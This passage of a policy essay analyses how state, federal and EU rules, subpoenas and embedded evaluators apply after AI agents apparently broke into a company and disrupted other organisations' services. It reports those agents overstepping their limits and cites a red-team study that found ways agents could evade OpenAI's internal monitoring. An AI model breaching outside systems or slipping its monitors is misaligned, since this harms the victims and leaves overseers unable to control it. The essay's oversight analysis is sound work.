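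OpenAI's agents broke into a company but injured nobody. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Politico report that the incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules. So did similar escapes that Anthropic and Meta disclosed days later. This probably helps explain why California sued under older laws. However, the duty to follow a published framework doesn't depend on an injury and may still be useful to the state.

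OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to extend the law to models in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. According to Constantin, OpenAI defined such incidents as conduct that "could bypass" another organisation's security controls and expose its confidential information. The word "could" means the definition would cover near misses, but it would leave out an agent that only knocks a website offline, which OpenAI treats as a reason to warn the victim. According to Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, OpenAI had notified 100 organisations by the end of September, including some whose services its models may have disrupted. California could reasonably write OpenAI's notification standard into the law.

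The maximum penalty of $1 million is small for these companies. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that the main duties cover, earns that much in about 18 hours. Several violations would cost more, but the deterrent is far weaker than the AI Act's, where the maximum fine rises with turnover.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has the same revenue threshold and a much shorter reporting deadline. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that developers must publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A 72-hour rule could let a regulator start asking questions while logs and memories are fresh. California served its subpoena 71 days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. A short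 deadline still depends on the developer noticing the incident, and OpenAI missed earlier signs for weeks.

Developers must also register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services by 1 January 2027. The office made its first full-time hire only in September, when Governor Kathy Hochul also said the state might require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). It opened its registration portal on 10 November, and a week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated enforcement unit (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). The law is not yet in force, so New York can't have enforced it.

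New York's reports could also help other states. California is fighting for a list of OpenAI's incidents, while New York may soon routinely receive confidential reports on new incidents. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes sharing the reports with other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. This would reduce duplication in cases like these, where states sent separate letters and subpoenas to the same company. Sharing also increases the chance of a leak, and some reports will describe weaknesses that victims have not yet fixed.

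| New power | Gap in the cases | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: documents | Regulators often did not know which records existed | First requests sent on 24 August |
| AI Act: evaluation and access | Regulators relied on companies' accounts of their models | None announced |
| AI Act: corrective measures and fines | Most remedies changed notices, settings or paperwork | None announced |
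| SB 53: published framework | Vague promises are hard to disprove | In force; California's complaint does not cite SB 53 on its first page |
| SB 53: reports within 15 days | Regulators learned of harm from the press or a company's announcement | In force, but did not cover the July break-in |
| RAISE Act: reports within 72 hours | The same, and regulators often started late | Not yet in force |

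### Trade secrets and xAI's lawsuit

xAI has gone to court against a different Californian law, which requires developers of generative AI to publish information about the data they used for training. On 29 December 2025, days before the law took effect, the company asked a federal court to block it. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the complaint as calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI argues that its choice of datasets is valuable because competitors don't know it, and that forcing the company to reveal it is unconstitutional.

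In the leading precedent, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that the government may owe a company compensation if it reveals trade secrets submitted under a promise of confidentiality. But a company has no such claim if it submitted the data in return for permission to sell its product, knowing that the government might publish them. California could argue that xAI knows the rules and chooses to do business there. xAI could reply that California gives it no licence in return and that it had collected much of its data before the law took effect.

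The trade secret argument is strongest against publication requirements. It is much weaker against SB 53, which lets companies redact, and against a subpoena, which sends documents only to a few officials, under a confidentiality order if a judge grants one. Even if xAI won, California could still investigate it. The public would lose more than the state would, because researchers and competitors who read a published summary may spot a false statement that an official would miss.

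xAI faces a similar duty in Europe, where the AI Act requires a public summary of training material. In 2025 it signed only the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for model developers, and not the chapters on transparency and copyright. It must therefore show in some other way that it meets those duties.

### Federal attempts to override the states

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A bipartisan House draft bill of June 2026 would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). It would also write existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework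 that would preempt state laws for 3 years*).

A Senate draft would go further, both by placing a legal duty of care on developers and letting the federal government block unsafe models, and by overriding state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises the September Reuters report on the draft.

A single national rule would spare companies from reporting the same incident under several definitions and deadlines. Illinois will add another set of rules in 2027. A federal power to block a model would also be stronger than anything in SB 53 or the RAISE Act. But the House draft would remove the states' new powers without replacing them with such a power.

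The effect of an override on these cases would depend on its wording. The phrase in the House draft would clearly cover SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but general laws on deception and nuisance do not target AI models, so Texas could still have pursued Pieces over its error rate. California's suit is harder to classify because it relies on general laws but asks a judge to order changes to how OpenAI tests models. OpenAI would surely argue that such an order targets development.

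Federal preemption would also make oversight depend on a single administration. When the FTC's case against Snap went to the Justice Department, nothing public followed. Without preemption, a state attorney general can still sue when a federal office does nothing.

### The Federal Trade Commission

Outsiders knew little about the FTC's inquiry into frontier developers when it began, but it has since become compulsory. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported on 30 September that the inquiry had started before the Hugging Face break-in. METR is a nonprofit that tests frontier systems. On 14 October, 85 days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, the agency sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that a spokesperson confirmed them.

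According to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, each demand runs to more than 50 pages and asks for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The agency also plans to make senior executives testify. Testimony can fill gaps in the written record. If nobody wrote down why OpenAI left a test unmonitored, an official can ask the person who made the decision.

The FTC's main law covers unfair or deceptive practices, so it has the same weaknesses as state consumer law when the harm happens in a laboratory. The agency's demands for marketing materials suggest it is looking for promises the companies made about their testing.

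The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the White House's AI task force. In October, after accusing Anthropic of "fraudulent" use of government systems, the task force announced that developers must immediately report and fix incidents. The consequences for a company that fails to comply are unclear. Incident reports sent to the task force could help the FTC choose its cases, but companies that expect this may write them more defensively.

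### The White House accord

Six companies agreed to outside auditors without a law requiring them when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

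The companies will therefore choose their auditors before the standards exist. An auditor can start by learning how a company works, but can't judge whether the company meets the standards until they are written. A company might also prefer an auditor who is likely to be lenient.

Duball reports that the accord is nonbinding. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who circulated the first draft, called it "a start". OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the companies would have to make the commitments more specific. The accord still has some indirect legal force, because a company that publicly promises an audit and then skips it could face a deception claim. That claim would be easier to prove if the companies published what the auditors may examine.

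### The evaluators inside the companies

Some outsiders already have access that no regulator has. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic said it had given six METR staff access much like its own employees', and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

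The comparison with banks overlooks that bank examiners work for the government and a bank can't make them leave, whereas METR's staff are inside Anthropic because Anthropic wants them there.

In November, OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

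Two outside researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, had earlier spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its internal agents, and they found problems that no regulator had. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, published in October, describes several ways an agent could avoid the monitoring. When the researchers began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. It now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

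The arrangement also depends on employees who are willing to talk. Duball cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with outside evaluators. One said they had been the contact for METR and Redwood in the review of the break-in. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies.

The dismissals may have been justified, since companies have to protect secrets even from trusted visitors. Even so, the dismissals show employees that helping an evaluator can be risky. California's SB 53 protects safety staff who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues, but not those who report them to private evaluators such as METR.

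### Who decides what outsiders see

| Route | Who decides what outsiders see | Who decides what the public learns | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's subpoena | The state asks; a judge settles disputes | The state, subject to court orders | According to the state, public material and a few dozen redacted messages |
| FTC demands | The agency asks; a judge settles disputes | Mostly the agency | Not public |
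| AI Act requests | The Commission asks; EU courts can review its decisions | Mostly the Commission | Answers not public |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, which grants wide access | METR, after any narrow redactions | Access announced in October |
| Assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI and the assessor, by agreement | The assessor, after any redactions or delays | Agreements announced in November |
| Accord auditors | Not settled | Not settled | Auditors due by 31 December |

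The voluntary route has so far produced more technical detail. Two specialists who spent three weeks inside OpenAI learned which training runs nobody was monitoring, while California had received little after 47 days. The researchers could ask follow-up questions and try an attack on the monitoring system. A lawyer drafting a subpoena has to guess what records exist, and the company's lawyers read the request as narrowly as they can.

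The comparison somewhat undervalues subpoenas. The researchers studied how OpenAI's monitoring worked, and a report on its weaknesses could help the company fix them. California wants to know who ignored a warning and when, and the answer could cause OpenAI to lose a lawsuit. An invited evaluator may never see the emails that would answer that question, and a company can refuse to renew access after an embarrassing report.

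The two routes can still complement each other. A regulator can learn from METR's report that OpenAI was not monitoring some training runs, so a state can ask for the log of those runs and for messages about them from a particular month, which is far more precise than asking for all known incidents.

The FTC may also seek evidence directly from evaluators. Its investigation covers METR, and it plans to send demands to other AI organisations. Their notes would give the agency an account the developer did not write, and could become evidence against the companies that let them in. Developers might respond by showing evaluators less or asking them to keep fewer notes. The FTC would lower that risk by asking the developer for the underlying records first and turning to the evaluator only if the developer refuses.
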